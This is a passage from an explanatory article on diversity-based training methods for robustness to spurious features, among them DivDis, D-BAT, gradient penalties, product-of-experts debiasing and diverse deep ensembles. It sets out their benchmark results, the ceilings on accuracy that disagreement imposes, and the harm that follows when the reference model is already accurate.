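The table gives worst-group accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions on the combination of label and spurious feature where a model is least accurate. Group DRO is an earlier method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

| Label and spurious feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
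| Waterbirds: type of bird, background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractiveness, smile | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA: heavy make-up, big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI: relation between sentences, negation | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

DivDis had the highest accuracy on five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin, but on wavy hair it did worse than ordinary training. The other two methods were at a disadvantage because they had no unlabelled pictures from the new setting. Group DRO also needs some training examples that contradict the spurious feature, and the researchers had removed them all.

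A separate test on Waterbirds shows that the improvement came from the heads' diversity, not just from choosing between them. When the researchers trained two models in the ordinary way and used labels to choose the better one, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. Leaving out the third term of the DivDis loss reduced accuracy much less, from 82.4% to 77.5%.

Lee and colleagues then compared DivDis with two ways of learning directly from labelled examples in the new setting. One adds the labelled examples that contradict the spurious feature to the ordinary training data. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128.

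DivDis needs so few labels because it uses them only to choose between two finished classifiers, whereas the other methods have to use them to learn how to classify. DivDis has already learned the second feature using the unlabelled pictures, which the other methods did not use. The comparison is therefore most relevant to a developer who can easily collect pictures from the new setting but finds them expensive to label.

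### Results on the original datasets

The advantage was smaller on the original Waterbirds data, where 5% of the training birds appear on the wrong background. When the researchers tuned both methods using bird and background labels, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% for DivDis and 86.7% for Just Train Twice. When they tuned for average accuracy, which doesn't require background labels, worst-group accuracy was 81.0% for DivDis and 62.5% for Just Train Twice. DivDis is therefore more useful when the developer doesn't know the spurious feature.

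On the original CelebA task, DivDis scored 55.0% whether or not tuning used labels for the spurious feature. Just Train Twice scored 81.1% with those labels and 40.6% without them.

Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on tissue images from Camelyon17, using about 456,000 labelled images and 600,000 unlabelled ones from a hospital outside the training data. DivDis was 90.4% accurate on the test hospital. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled images reached 86.7%, although DivDis also had a few extra labels for choosing a head.

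The result was weaker on the chest X-rays, where the drain is the spurious feature. The measure was how often the classifier gave a patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than one without. This figure rose only from 71.7% to 73.7% for patients without a drain and stayed at about 90% for patients with one, so the classifier was still much better at recognising a collapsed lung in patients who had already been treated.

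### Comparing gradients instead of answers

DivDis and D-BAT compare models' answers on extra inputs. Another approach compares the models' input gradients on the training examples. A model's input gradient lists how much its score would change if each input value increased slightly.

Suppose a picture consists of just two numbers: $a$, which is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and $b$, which is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. An animal classifier with the score $2a$ has the gradient (2, 0), and a background classifier with the score $2b$ has the gradient (0, 2). A positive score means "cow" and a negative score means "camel". Both classifiers give the training example, a cow on grass, a score of 2. For a cow on sand, the animal classifier's score is still 2, but the background classifier's is −2. The models agree on the training example, but their different gradients make them disagree further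 away from it.

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, train several models together and penalise the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\cos^2(\nabla f,\nabla g)=\frac{(\nabla f\cdot\nabla g)^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2\,\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

The squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients is zero when they are perpendicular, as they are for the animal and background classifiers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions, so a reversed copy again gets the same penalty as an exact one. Ross and colleagues also show that if random noise changes the input very slightly, the mutual information between the resulting changes in the two scores is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\cos^2)$, which is 0.347 for gradients 45 degrees apart.

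The researchers tested the gradient penalty by predicting deaths in intensive care from only 1,000 training examples. They compared it with two older methods that reward models for making different predictions on the training data. When this reward had a low weight, the older methods behaved like ordinary training. Above a narrow range of useful weights, they produced one model that predicted death for every patient and another that predicted survival for all of them. With the gradient penalty, accuracy fell gradually as the weight increased.

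The gradient penalty also gave the best ensemble in this test. That ensemble ranked a patient who died above one who survived 71.1% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the better of the two older methods and 68.4% for ordinary training with different random starts. With the full dataset of over a million examples, the penalty had no advantage over ordinary training. Ross and colleagues suggest that small datasets allow a wider range of solutions.

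The separate models also made more medical sense. Ordinary models tended to associate high creatinine with a slightly lower risk of death. This puzzled two intensive-care doctors, because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. Other measurements in the data carry much of the same information as creatinine, so a model can predict well even if it has the wrong sign for creatinine. When the researchers trained two models with the gradient penalty, one associated high creatinine with a higher risk.

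### Why gradients are harder to use for images

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar penalty to images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Any one tile was enough to predict the training labels. The researchers trained 32 ordinary models, and all relied only on the handwritten digit.

With the penalty, some of the 32 models learned to use the other tiles. The table shows the accuracy of the best model for each tile when the other three tiles were random. The last column shows the accuracy of the same kind of network when only that tile predicted the training labels. Chance accuracy is 50%.

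| Tile | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Only this tile predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7 | 95.6 | 99.7 |
| House number | 50.0 | 81.8 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 51.2 | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Vehicle | 50.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

Teney and colleagues first tried training the models one after the other, but each new model just relied on a different pixel of the same digit. Training all the models together worked better, which is the opposite of what Pagliardini's group found for D-BAT. This may be because Teney's method compares the models' gradients, while D-BAT compares their predictions. Using another pixel of the same digit changes a model's gradient but hardly changes its predictions, so it satisfies a gradient penalty but not D-BAT's loss.

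Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) explain in *Predicting is not Understanding* why two models with perpendicular gradients may not differ in any useful way. Real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so the models can respond differently to changes that never occur in photographs, such as a change to one isolated pixel, and still give identical answers on every real picture.

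The 2022 method therefore adds a penalty on sensitivity to unnatural changes. It first learns from unlabelled images how real pictures vary, then penalises any part of a model's gradient that doesn't match this variation. With eight models, the average of the best accuracies on the four tiles rose from 63.0% to 76.2%. Without the penalty, 1,024 models reached only 71.9%. But like DivDis, the method now needs unlabelled images, ideally from the new setting.

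On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues raised accuracy on the test hospital from 68.4% to 82.5% using 12 models. The higher figure assumes that the best of the 12 is chosen, and the best models for one new hospital were usually not the best for another. Lee and colleagues cite the gap between 82.5% and their own 90.4% as evidence that comparing models' answers works better on large datasets. But Teney and colleagues' 2022 experiment trained only new classifiers on top of an existing network's frozen features, so the gap may have little to do with how the methods measure diversity.

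Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis more directly with the 2021 gradient method on the four-tile images. DivDis with four heads had an average accuracy of 73.5% across the tiles, about the same as 16 separate models trained with the gradient penalty (72.9%). When the researchers doubled the width and height of the images, the 16 models learned only the digit, while DivDis still reached 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing. DivDis hardly learned the vehicles at either size, with an accuracy of about 53%. It also had unlabelled images with every combination of tiles, which the 2021 method doesn't use. With 96 models, the gradient method did better than DivDis on the original images.

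The gradient penalty also works poorly when the models share a network that is still being trained. The network can store the same feature twice, with each head using a different copy. The heads' gradients with respect to the stored features are then perpendicular, even though the heads give the same answers. DivDis would penalise those identical answers, so its models can share a network.

### Later methods with several heads

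Research since 2022 has kept several heads on one network but used their differences in other ways. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) gives more weight to the heads that best fit a few labelled examples from the new setting, rather than keeping only one, and retrains none of them. *Diversify and Conquer* uses disagreement between heads to detect outliers. It trains each head partly on its own predictions for unlabelled data, so the heads develop different biases without the need to train separate networks.

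In August 2026, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* introduced a method for satellite images that trains heads to disagree on blurred images. The researchers first train a network normally and freeze it, then attach five new heads and train only these. They measure the heads' disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, weighted by 0.3.

The researchers chose blur by testing how five independently trained networks responded to altered images. The entropy of the networks' average prediction was 0.076 on clean images and 0.104 on images rotated by 90 degrees, so rotation hardly affected the networks' confidence. Strong blur raised the entropy to 0.752, more than any other change the researchers tested, including random noise (0.650).

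This loss encourages disagreement rather than independence, since the divergence is highest when the five heads are certain of five different classes. The objection to reversed answers matters less here because nobody uses the heads' answers on blurred images. The heads only need to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, even if they all rely on the same features.

The researchers compared three networks with five heads each against an ordinary ensemble of five complete networks. They set each system to accept 95% of familiar images and measured what share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. On one collection of aerial photographs, the multi-headed design lowered that share from 23.7% to 14.8% for one type of network and from 33.6% to 32.0% for another. It also used about 38% fewer parameters, and its accuracy on familiar images was within 0.14 points of the ordinary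 ensemble's.

The method was less reliable when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of land similar to those in the training data. In one such test, which used disagreement between the heads as the warning signal, the detector for the second type of network wrongly accepted 39.5% of the unfamiliar images. The rate was 36.0% for heads trained without the disagreement term and 31.2% for the five complete networks.

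## What goes wrong when the reference model is already right?

Disagreement training works best when the reference model is often wrong on the disagreement data. But these data have no labels, so a developer rarely knows how often the reference is wrong. If the reference is right about most of the examples, a main model that contradicts it on every one will be wrong about most of them.

### A ceiling on the main model's accuracy

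Suppose the reference model classifies 90 of 100 unlabelled pictures correctly, so the reference accuracy $r$ is 0.9. The main model can only improve on the reference by disagreeing with it on the other 10. Once the main model has corrected all 10, every further disagreement replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

The same reasoning works for any reference accuracy and any disagreement rate $\delta$. The reference's error rate is $1-r$. If $\delta$ is no higher than this, the best case is that every disagreement corrects an error, which gives an accuracy of $r+\delta$. If $\delta$ is higher, the main model can correct every error but must also lose right answers on a share $\delta-(1-r)$ of the pictures. A single formula covers both cases:

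$$\text{accuracy of the main model}\;\le\;1-\big|\delta-(1-r)\big|.$$

The ceiling on accuracy rises until the disagreement rate reaches the reference's error rate. After that, each further point of disagreement lowers accuracy by at least a point. The table uses $r=0.9$ and 100 pictures. The ceiling holds for any number of classes, but the last column assumes two.

| Disagreement rate | Errors corrected, at most | Right answers lost, at least | Highest possible accuracy | Lowest possible accuracy |
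|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |

To reach the ceiling, the main model has to disagree with the reference on exactly the 10 pictures the reference gets wrong. If it disagreed on 10 pictures chosen at random, it would on average correct one error and lose nine right answers, which would bring its accuracy to 82%. In a two-class task, the main model beats the reference only if more than half of its disagreements fall on the reference's errors. There are only 10 errors, so it can't beat the reference if it disagrees on 20 or more pictures. The disagreement term doesn't help find the errors, because it rewards disagreement whether or not the reference is right.

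D-BAT's loss is lowest when the two models disagree on every picture. In a two-class task, this gives the main model an accuracy of $1-r$, where $r$ is the reference model's accuracy. DivDis rewards independence, and independent models disagree on half the pictures if each predicts both classes equally often. At that disagreement rate, the main model's accuracy can reach 100% when $r=0.5$, but at most 50% when $r=0$ and 60% when $r=0.9$.

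When a method succeeds even though the reference model is accurate, the main model must have disagreed with the reference much less often than would minimise the loss. On Camelyon17, for example, if the reference was right on 80.3% of the test images and the D-BAT model on 93.1%, the two disagreed on between 13% and 27% of them. D-BAT's loss would have been lowest if they had disagreed on every image, but Pagliardini's group had set the disagreement weight to one millionth.

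### How the harm reaches the training task

A developer might accept mistakes on the disagreement data if the main model still performed well on inputs like the training data. But the two datasets may overlap. Suppose both contain cows on grass, equally often, and the reference model is certain of the correct answer, "cow". If $p$ is the main model's probability for "cow", the total loss on these pictures is

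$$-\ln p-\alpha\ln(1-p).$$

The first term rewards the correct label and the second rewards disagreement. The total is lowest at $p=1/(1+\alpha)$, by the calculation used earlier to compare surrogate losses. Without the disagreement term, training would push $p$ towards 1.

| Disagreement weight $\alpha$ | Confidence in the correct label | Label loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
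| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

At a weight of 0.25, the main model still classifies the picture correctly, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal the damage. In a two-class task, the model gives both classes equal probability at a weight of 1, and at higher weights it gets a lower total loss by misclassifying a training example.

Making the reference slightly less certain helps little. If it assigns "cow" a probability of 0.95, D-BAT's loss is lowest when the new model assigns "cow" a probability of $1.056/(1+\alpha)$, which is 0.84 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 0.53 at $\alpha = 1$.

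The damage also depends on how common the familiar pictures are in the disagreement data. In the domino images, the familiar combinations make up all of the training data and a share $r$ of the disagreement data, so the confidence becomes $1/(1+\alpha r)$. With $\alpha = 5$, it falls below one half when $r$ exceeds 0.2. The formula assumes the network treats training and unlabelled images alike. If the network can distinguish them, it can satisfy both losses through the dataset shortcut described earlier.

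### Where D-BAT and DivDis work best

Benoit and colleagues examined how reference accuracy affects the two methods, starting with points in a square. The correct rule separates left from right, while the spurious rule separates top from bottom. All the training points lie in two diagonally opposite quarters, where the rules agree. The reference model has learned the spurious rule, and every classifier is a straight line through the centre. The researchers raised $r$ from 0 to 0.5 by taking more of the disagreement data from the training quarters.

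Their first proposition is that D-BAT recovers the correct rule at $r=0$, while a sequential version of DivDis recovers it at $r=0.5$. At $r=0$, DivDis finds a diagonal line that disagrees with the reference on only half of the disagreement data and is right on three quarters of the whole square. At $r=0.5$, D-BAT reverses the reference everywhere, so it misclassifies every training point.

The result for D-BAT at $r=0.5$ depends on the strong assumption that classifiers give only probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so a single agreement makes D-BAT's loss infinite. Benoit and colleagues conclude that reversal is best whatever the disagreement weight. But ordinary cross-entropy is also infinite when a classifier is certain of a wrong label, so the reversed classifier has an infinite label loss too. With less extreme probabilities, the formula above implies that a flexible classifier would keep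 the training labels at $r=0.5$ if the weight is below 2. The proposition is best read as describing what happens when the disagreement term dominates, and the researchers note that reversal in practice requires a large enough weight.

Their experiments on the square showed the same pattern. As $r$ increased, D-BAT's line rotated gradually from the correct rule towards the reversed one. With a small neural network in place of the lines, D-BAT misclassified training points at $r=0.25$ and $r=0.5$, but sequential DivDis did not. The original DivDis, which trains both classifiers together, found both rules at $r=0.5$ but missed the correct one at $r=0$.

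The researchers then varied $r$ in the digit and vehicle dominoes and tested the models on random pairings. D-BAT was again most accurate at $r=0$ and DivDis at $r=0.5$. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. Every method became less accurate as $r$ increased above 0.5, and all were at chance level at $r=1$, because the disagreement data then contained only the training combinations. The dominoes with clothing gave similar results.

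The differences were smaller on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The task was to classify hair colour, and gender matched hair colour perfectly in the training data. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent for three versions of the disagreement data, with $r$ measured for a classifier that relies on gender.

| Reference accuracy $r$ | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
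| 0 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 1 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

Each method did best at its predicted value of $r$, but D-BAT had no advantage over DivDis even at $r=0$. Both lost much more accuracy between $r=0.5$ and $r=1$ than between $r=0$ and $r=0.5$. For a developer with photographs like these, an accurate reference model is a bigger problem than choosing the wrong one of these two loss functions.

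### Why tuning the weight or adding models did not help

In the main domino experiments, the disagreement weight was 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis, both high enough to cause the damage calculated above. Tuning the weights did not meaningfully change the overall pattern. Benoit and colleagues tried several weights and chose the best one for each value of $r$, using labelled images with random pairings. D-BAT still worked best at $r=0$ and DivDis at $r=0.5$.

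Higher weights on the disagreement term generally gave higher accuracy, probably because the digits already predict every training label, so only that term pushes the network to learn the vehicles. A lower weight interferes less with fitting the labels, but it also weakens the push to learn the vehicles.

Training more D-BAT models did not help. On the modified Waterbirds, the third, fourth and fifth models had a worst-group accuracy of about 45%, well below the second model's. With DivDis, the best head's accuracy on Office-Home fell from 55.9% with two heads to 53.1% with five. Accuracy on Waterbirds also declined as the number of heads rose to 64. The researchers suspect that training no longer optimises the loss well when the loss averages over so many pairs of heads (2,016 pairs for 64 heads).

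The group's second proposition, about 2,047 useless models, shows why diversity alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a smaller example with four pictures and two classes, one model is wrong on all four pictures, and six others are each right on a different pair. Any two of these seven models agree on at most two pictures, so the set is as diverse as the proposition requires, but no model is right on more than half the pictures.

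The proof extends this pattern using a construction from error-correcting codes. A similar result holds for some tasks with more classes. For example, with three classes and nine pictures, there can be 26 models such that any two agree on at most three pictures and each is right on at most three.

### The same data can give different reference accuracies

Reference accuracy depends on both the reference model and the data. This explains why the best network in the earlier experiment depended on the disagreement data.

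The test images came from the same distribution as the disagreement data, so the ceiling applies directly. A main model that reversed every answer the reference gave would score 100% if the reference was always wrong and 50% if it was right half the time. The simple network scored fairly close to this, with 89.2% in the first case and 55.4% in the second.

Benoit and colleagues replaced the simple network with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, and repeated the experiment. The transformer's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.1% when its reference became right half the time, while the ResNet-18's fell from 79.0% to 58.1%. When the researchers mixed the two original datasets in intermediate proportions, one network gradually improved as the other got worse.

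The group's comparison with ordinary training shows how much the benefit can depend on the reference. On the modified Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 30.1%. D-BAT raised this to 67.7% and DivDis to 70.5%. On Office-Home, the best ordinary model, a vision transformer, had an accuracy of 75.9%. D-BAT's second model reached 79.2%, but the better DivDis head reached 70.7%.

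That loss could have a cause other than an accurate reference, such as the shared network on which DivDis trains its heads. DivDis's accuracy fell to 10.3% with another pretrained transformer, which reached 55.5% after ordinary training. The D-BAT result shows that a moderately accurate reference need not cause harm. On this task, the researchers tuned D-BAT's weight between 0.0001 and 0.1, far below the 5 used for the dominoes.

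### Discounting what the reference model gets right

Research on debiasing, which tries to stop models from relying on spurious features, has a closely related problem. A developer trains a reference model meant to learn only the spurious features, then trains the main model on the same labelled examples, giving less weight to those the reference gets right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "be different" supervision.

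Unlike a disagreement term, this approach uses the labels to identify where the reference model is right, so the main model doesn't have to contradict correct answers. If the reference is right too often, though, the main model has little left to learn from.

One common version, product of experts, adds the raw scores of the frozen reference and the main model, then trains the main model so that the combined prediction fits the labels. After training, the developer uses the main model alone. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) used a method of this kind in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, with references built around known biases. They point out that a model cannot simply ignore these biases, because they involve features essential to the task.

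In a two-class example, let $w$ and $m$ be the raw scores that the reference and the main model give the correct class. The gradient on $m$ has size $1-\sigma(w+m)$, where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. When the main model is undecided ($m=0$), this size is 0.01 if the reference gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, 0.5 if the reference is also undecided, and 0.99 if the reference gives the correct class a probability of 0.01. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the reference gets confidently wrong.

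Training a model to disagree with a reference model that is already right can lower its accuracy on data like the training data. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, give two reasons. Their method assumes that the test data will differ from the training data, so it doesn't optimise for the training distribution, and it also reduces the effective amount of training data.

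An overconfident reference can also reverse the main model's predictions. With unlimited data, the combined prediction matches the true class probabilities, so the main model's probabilities are proportional to the true ones divided by the reference's. Suppose 90% of the training pictures that look a certain way are labelled "cow" and the rest "camel". If the reference gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, both ratios are 1 and the main model gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the reference gives "cow" 0.99, the ratios are 0.91 for "cow" and 10 for "camel", and the main model gives "cow" a probability of 0.08.

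*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021) shows that errors on the training distribution occur when the reference model gives its answer a higher probability than that answer really has. Making an overconfident reference better calibrated can therefore improve the main model on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

### What happened when the reference became stronger

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, tested product of experts with references of different sizes. They used a small language model as the reference, rather than building one around a known bias, because they assumed it would learn mainly superficial cues. The main model was BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters.

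The researchers trained both models on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs introduced earlier, and also tested them on HANS. In HANS, the sentences in each pair share most of their words, but the first implies the second in only half of the pairs. A model that relies on shared words therefore gets the other half wrong. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training of the main model | MNLI | HANS, implied | HANS, not implied |
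|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| Reference with 4.4 million parameters | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| Reference with 41.4 million parameters | 28 | 3 | 97 |

The small reference model was right on 66.9% of MNLI examples. Using it lowered the main model's accuracy on MNLI by about three points and more than doubled its accuracy on the harder half of HANS. With the largest reference model, the main model was less accurate on MNLI than guessing among the three classes.

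Sanh and colleagues say the stronger references improved performance on unfamiliar data at the expense of familiar data. The 97% figure alone would support this, but the main model was right on only 3% of the other half. Its average over both halves was 50%, compared with 62% for ordinary training and 69% with the small reference. It had learned to answer "not implied" for almost every pair with many shared words, reversing the spurious rule instead of learning a better one.

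Their explanation is that a larger reference is confidently right on more examples, so those examples contribute almost nothing to training. Its few remaining confident mistakes each have a large effect. Overconfidence may also have contributed, since it could explain why accuracy fell below chance.

Even a weak reference can learn something useful. In a question-answering task, the small reference scored only 41.1 out of 100, yet product of experts lowered the main model's score from 88.7 to 83.1. The researchers suggest that this reference had learned more useful information than the one for MNLI, so discounting all of it hurt the main model.

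Image classifiers show the same effect. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains the reference and main models at the same time. The reference's loss emphasises examples that are already easy for it, which makes it rely more heavily on the easiest cue. Each example's weight in the main model's training is the reference's label loss divided by the sum of both models' label losses.

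Suppose the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. The example's weight is 0.09 if the reference gives that label 0.95, and 0.82 if the reference gives it 0.1.

Jungsoo Lee, who was not involved in DivDis, led two studies of this method. The first, *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee et al., 2022), changed only the reference network in a task that involved classifying faces by age, with gender as the spurious feature. Replacing a three-layer reference with a ResNet-18 raised the reference's accuracy on faces that contradicted the spurious pattern from 57.0% to 74.0%. The main model's accuracy on balanced test data fell from 80.5% to 73.4%.

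The second study, *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022), changed the reference's training data. In a set of coloured digits, 1% of the examples had an unusual colour. The main model's accuracy was 58.5% when the reference trained on all of these unusual examples, and 81.6% when the reference trained on only a fifth of them. The main model's own training data was the same in both cases.

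A useful reference is wrong on the exceptions but still good at the spurious task, so it is accurate on typical examples. When the researchers also removed four fifths of the typical examples, the main model's accuracy fell back to 63.2%.

Making the reference model too biased can also harm the main model. In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023), amplifying the reference's bias helped up to a point, but amplifying it further made the main model less accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The paper tentatively suggests that this happens because the main model receives smaller gradients.

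### When there is little bias to remove

If a developer applies debiasing to data with no important spurious feature, the reference model learns the real task, and the method discounts the examples that the main model needs. Kuang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Debiasing* (2024) by varying the link between colour and digit in the training data.

Another experiment used a reference model trained on images with shuffled patches. Shuffling destroys the shape of a digit but leaves its colour, so the reference cannot easily learn the real task. The table shows percentage accuracy on balanced test data.

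| Link between colour and digit in training | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Learning from Failure, shuffled reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |
| Weak, affecting few examples | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| Strong, affecting all examples | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |

Learning from Failure improved accuracy when colour was strongly linked to the digit, but lowered it by about 24 points when there was no link. Shuffling the reference's images removed almost all of that drop, which is good evidence that it happened because the reference had learned digit shapes. On small photographs with no spurious feature, however, the method lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 52.0%, and shuffling recovered only about a third of the drop.

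Datasets with little bias may be more common than the standard debiasing benchmarks suggest. Kuang and colleagues estimated the share of examples with a feature at least moderately predictive of the label. The share was 8% for one attribute in a large photograph collection and 15% in a dataset of criminal risk scores, but 100% in the benchmarks.

Some methods do less damage in these conditions. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020) tested two methods on a question-answering dataset in which only 1% of examples contained all the biases under study. Scores on familiar and unfamiliar data changed by less than half a point. This is plausibly because the reference models capture specific biases, so they are less able to learn the whole task than a general-purpose network.

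Recent work still relies on limiting what the reference can learn. An April 2026 paper, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, discounts examples according to a biased reference's confidence. References often memorise the exceptions within a few passes through the data. To prevent this, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, train a diffusion model on the biased images and use the images it generates to train the reference, which is never trained on the real exceptions.

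Ciranni's method outperformed earlier ones on four image benchmarks. But it assumes that the spurious feature matches the label in at least about 95% of the training images, so that the generated images mostly reproduce the spurious pattern. If the original images contained no such pattern, the generated ones would presumably show the real features, and the reference model would again learn the task it was meant not to learn.

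## Does encouraging disagreement harm strong models on ordinary data?

D-BAT keeps its reference model frozen and rewards disagreement only on inputs separate from the labelled training data. Many ensemble methods instead train all their models, called members, at the same time, so the references each member is compared with keep changing. They also compute the disagreement term on the labelled training data, so the members have to fit each picture's label while differing from one another on that picture. (The 100 networks in Scimeca's comparison also trained jointly, but they had separate images to disagree on.) The developer then averages the members' predictions, usually to classify more data of the same kind.

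### Splitting the loss of an ensemble

Let $p_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives the correct class, and $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities over all $M$ members. The cross-entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction is

$$-\ln\bar p\;=\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(-\ln p_i)\;-\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\frac{\bar p}{p_i}}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

The first term on the right is the members' average loss. The diversity is never negative, and it is zero only if all members give the correct class the same probability. Averaging therefore never gives a higher loss than the members' average, although it can still lower accuracy.

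Raising diversity usually changes the members' losses too, so more diversity isn't necessarily better, even though the formula seems to imply it is. The table shows two pictures, each before and after two members' predictions move apart.

| Probabilities for the correct class | Average member loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy picture: 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Easy picture: 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.260 | 0.031 | 0.229 |
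| Hard picture: 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Hard picture: 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 |

On the easy picture, both members start confident and correct. Lowering one member's confidence to 0.60 adds 0.031 of diversity but raises the average loss by 0.250, so the ensemble's loss rises more than twentyfold. No change could have reduced the ensemble's loss by more than 0.010, because it started at 0.010. On the hard picture, one member improves while the other gets worse, so their average loss stays the same and the ensemble's loss falls by the full amount of the added diversity.

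### A test with 574 ensembles

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested how this trade-off works out in practice. In one version of their experiment, the members minimise

$$\text{average member loss}\;-\;\alpha\times\text{diversity}.$$

At $\alpha=0$, the members train independently, as in an ordinary ensemble. At $\alpha=1$, the objective is the ensemble's loss. A negative weight discourages disagreement. The researchers also tried three other measures of diversity: the variance of the members' probabilities for the correct class, and two versions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The first version compares each member with the average of the others, and the second compares all the members at once.

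The researchers trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, with three members per ensemble on ImageNet and four on the other datasets. The small networks were LeNet and an eight-layer ResNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18 and DenseNet. Where they had enough compute, the researchers counted a result as better or worse only if it differed from that of ordinary ensembles by more than two standard errors.

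Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. Among 134 large-network ensembles, it worsened 61%, made no clear difference to 29% and improved only 10%. Every measure of disagreement worsened at least half of the large-network ensembles. The choice of measure mattered more for small networks, where rewarding variance improved all 20 ensembles, but comparing each member with the others improved 10 of 23 and worsened 11.

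Discouraging disagreement had nearly the opposite effect. It worsened 56% of 82 small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did at least as well as ordinary ones. Abe and colleagues suggest that penalising disagreement reduces the random variation between trained networks, as using larger networks also seems to, but they have not tested this explanation.

On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.49% accurate. With disagreement encouraged, accuracy fell to 71.10% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 70.16% at $\alpha=0.9$. Mildly discouraging disagreement, at $\alpha=-0.1$, gave 71.37%. The researchers lacked the resources for enough runs to estimate the random variation, so only the drop at $\alpha=0.9$ is large enough to take seriously on its own.

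The change from benefit to harm can be gradual. On a tabular forest dataset, networks with two layers of 32 units improved at every disagreement weight the researchers tried, while networks with eight layers of 1,024 units always got worse. Networks with eight layers of 512 units improved at small weights but did worse than the ordinary ensemble at larger ones.

### Which predictions become more diverse?

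A disagreement term would do little harm if it affected only the pictures the members would otherwise get wrong, but it can't reliably distinguish those pictures from the rest.

Abe and colleagues checked which predictions the term affected. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they measured how much the members of a diversity-trained ensemble differed and whether an ordinary ensemble classified the image correctly. They called the ordinary ensemble's share of correct answers the counterfactual accuracy. The most diverse predictions were mostly on images that the ordinary ensemble got right, and this share grew as the encouragement got stronger.

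Disagreement followed this pattern in both small and large networks, but according to Abe and colleagues, it harms large networks more. Large networks make many predictions like those on the easy picture in the table, where disagreement can only do harm. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks, for example, was at least 90% confident on about 55% of ImageNet's validation images, and about 95% of those predictions were right. Small networks make more predictions like those on the hard picture. The accuracy ceiling for a frozen reference has the same cause, because a model that is rarely wrong leaves few errors for disagreement to correct.

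If this explanation is right, the harm should be smaller in regression, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. When the researchers trained large networks on image classes with squared error instead of cross-entropy, encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. These were still classification datasets, so the result supports the explanation but is weaker evidence about ordinary regression tasks.

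Label smoothing provides weaker evidence. It trains a network towards a target slightly below complete certainty, which should make disagreement less harmful. Smoothing reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell as the encouragement to disagree increased. Either the smoothing was too mild or overconfidence is only part of the problem.

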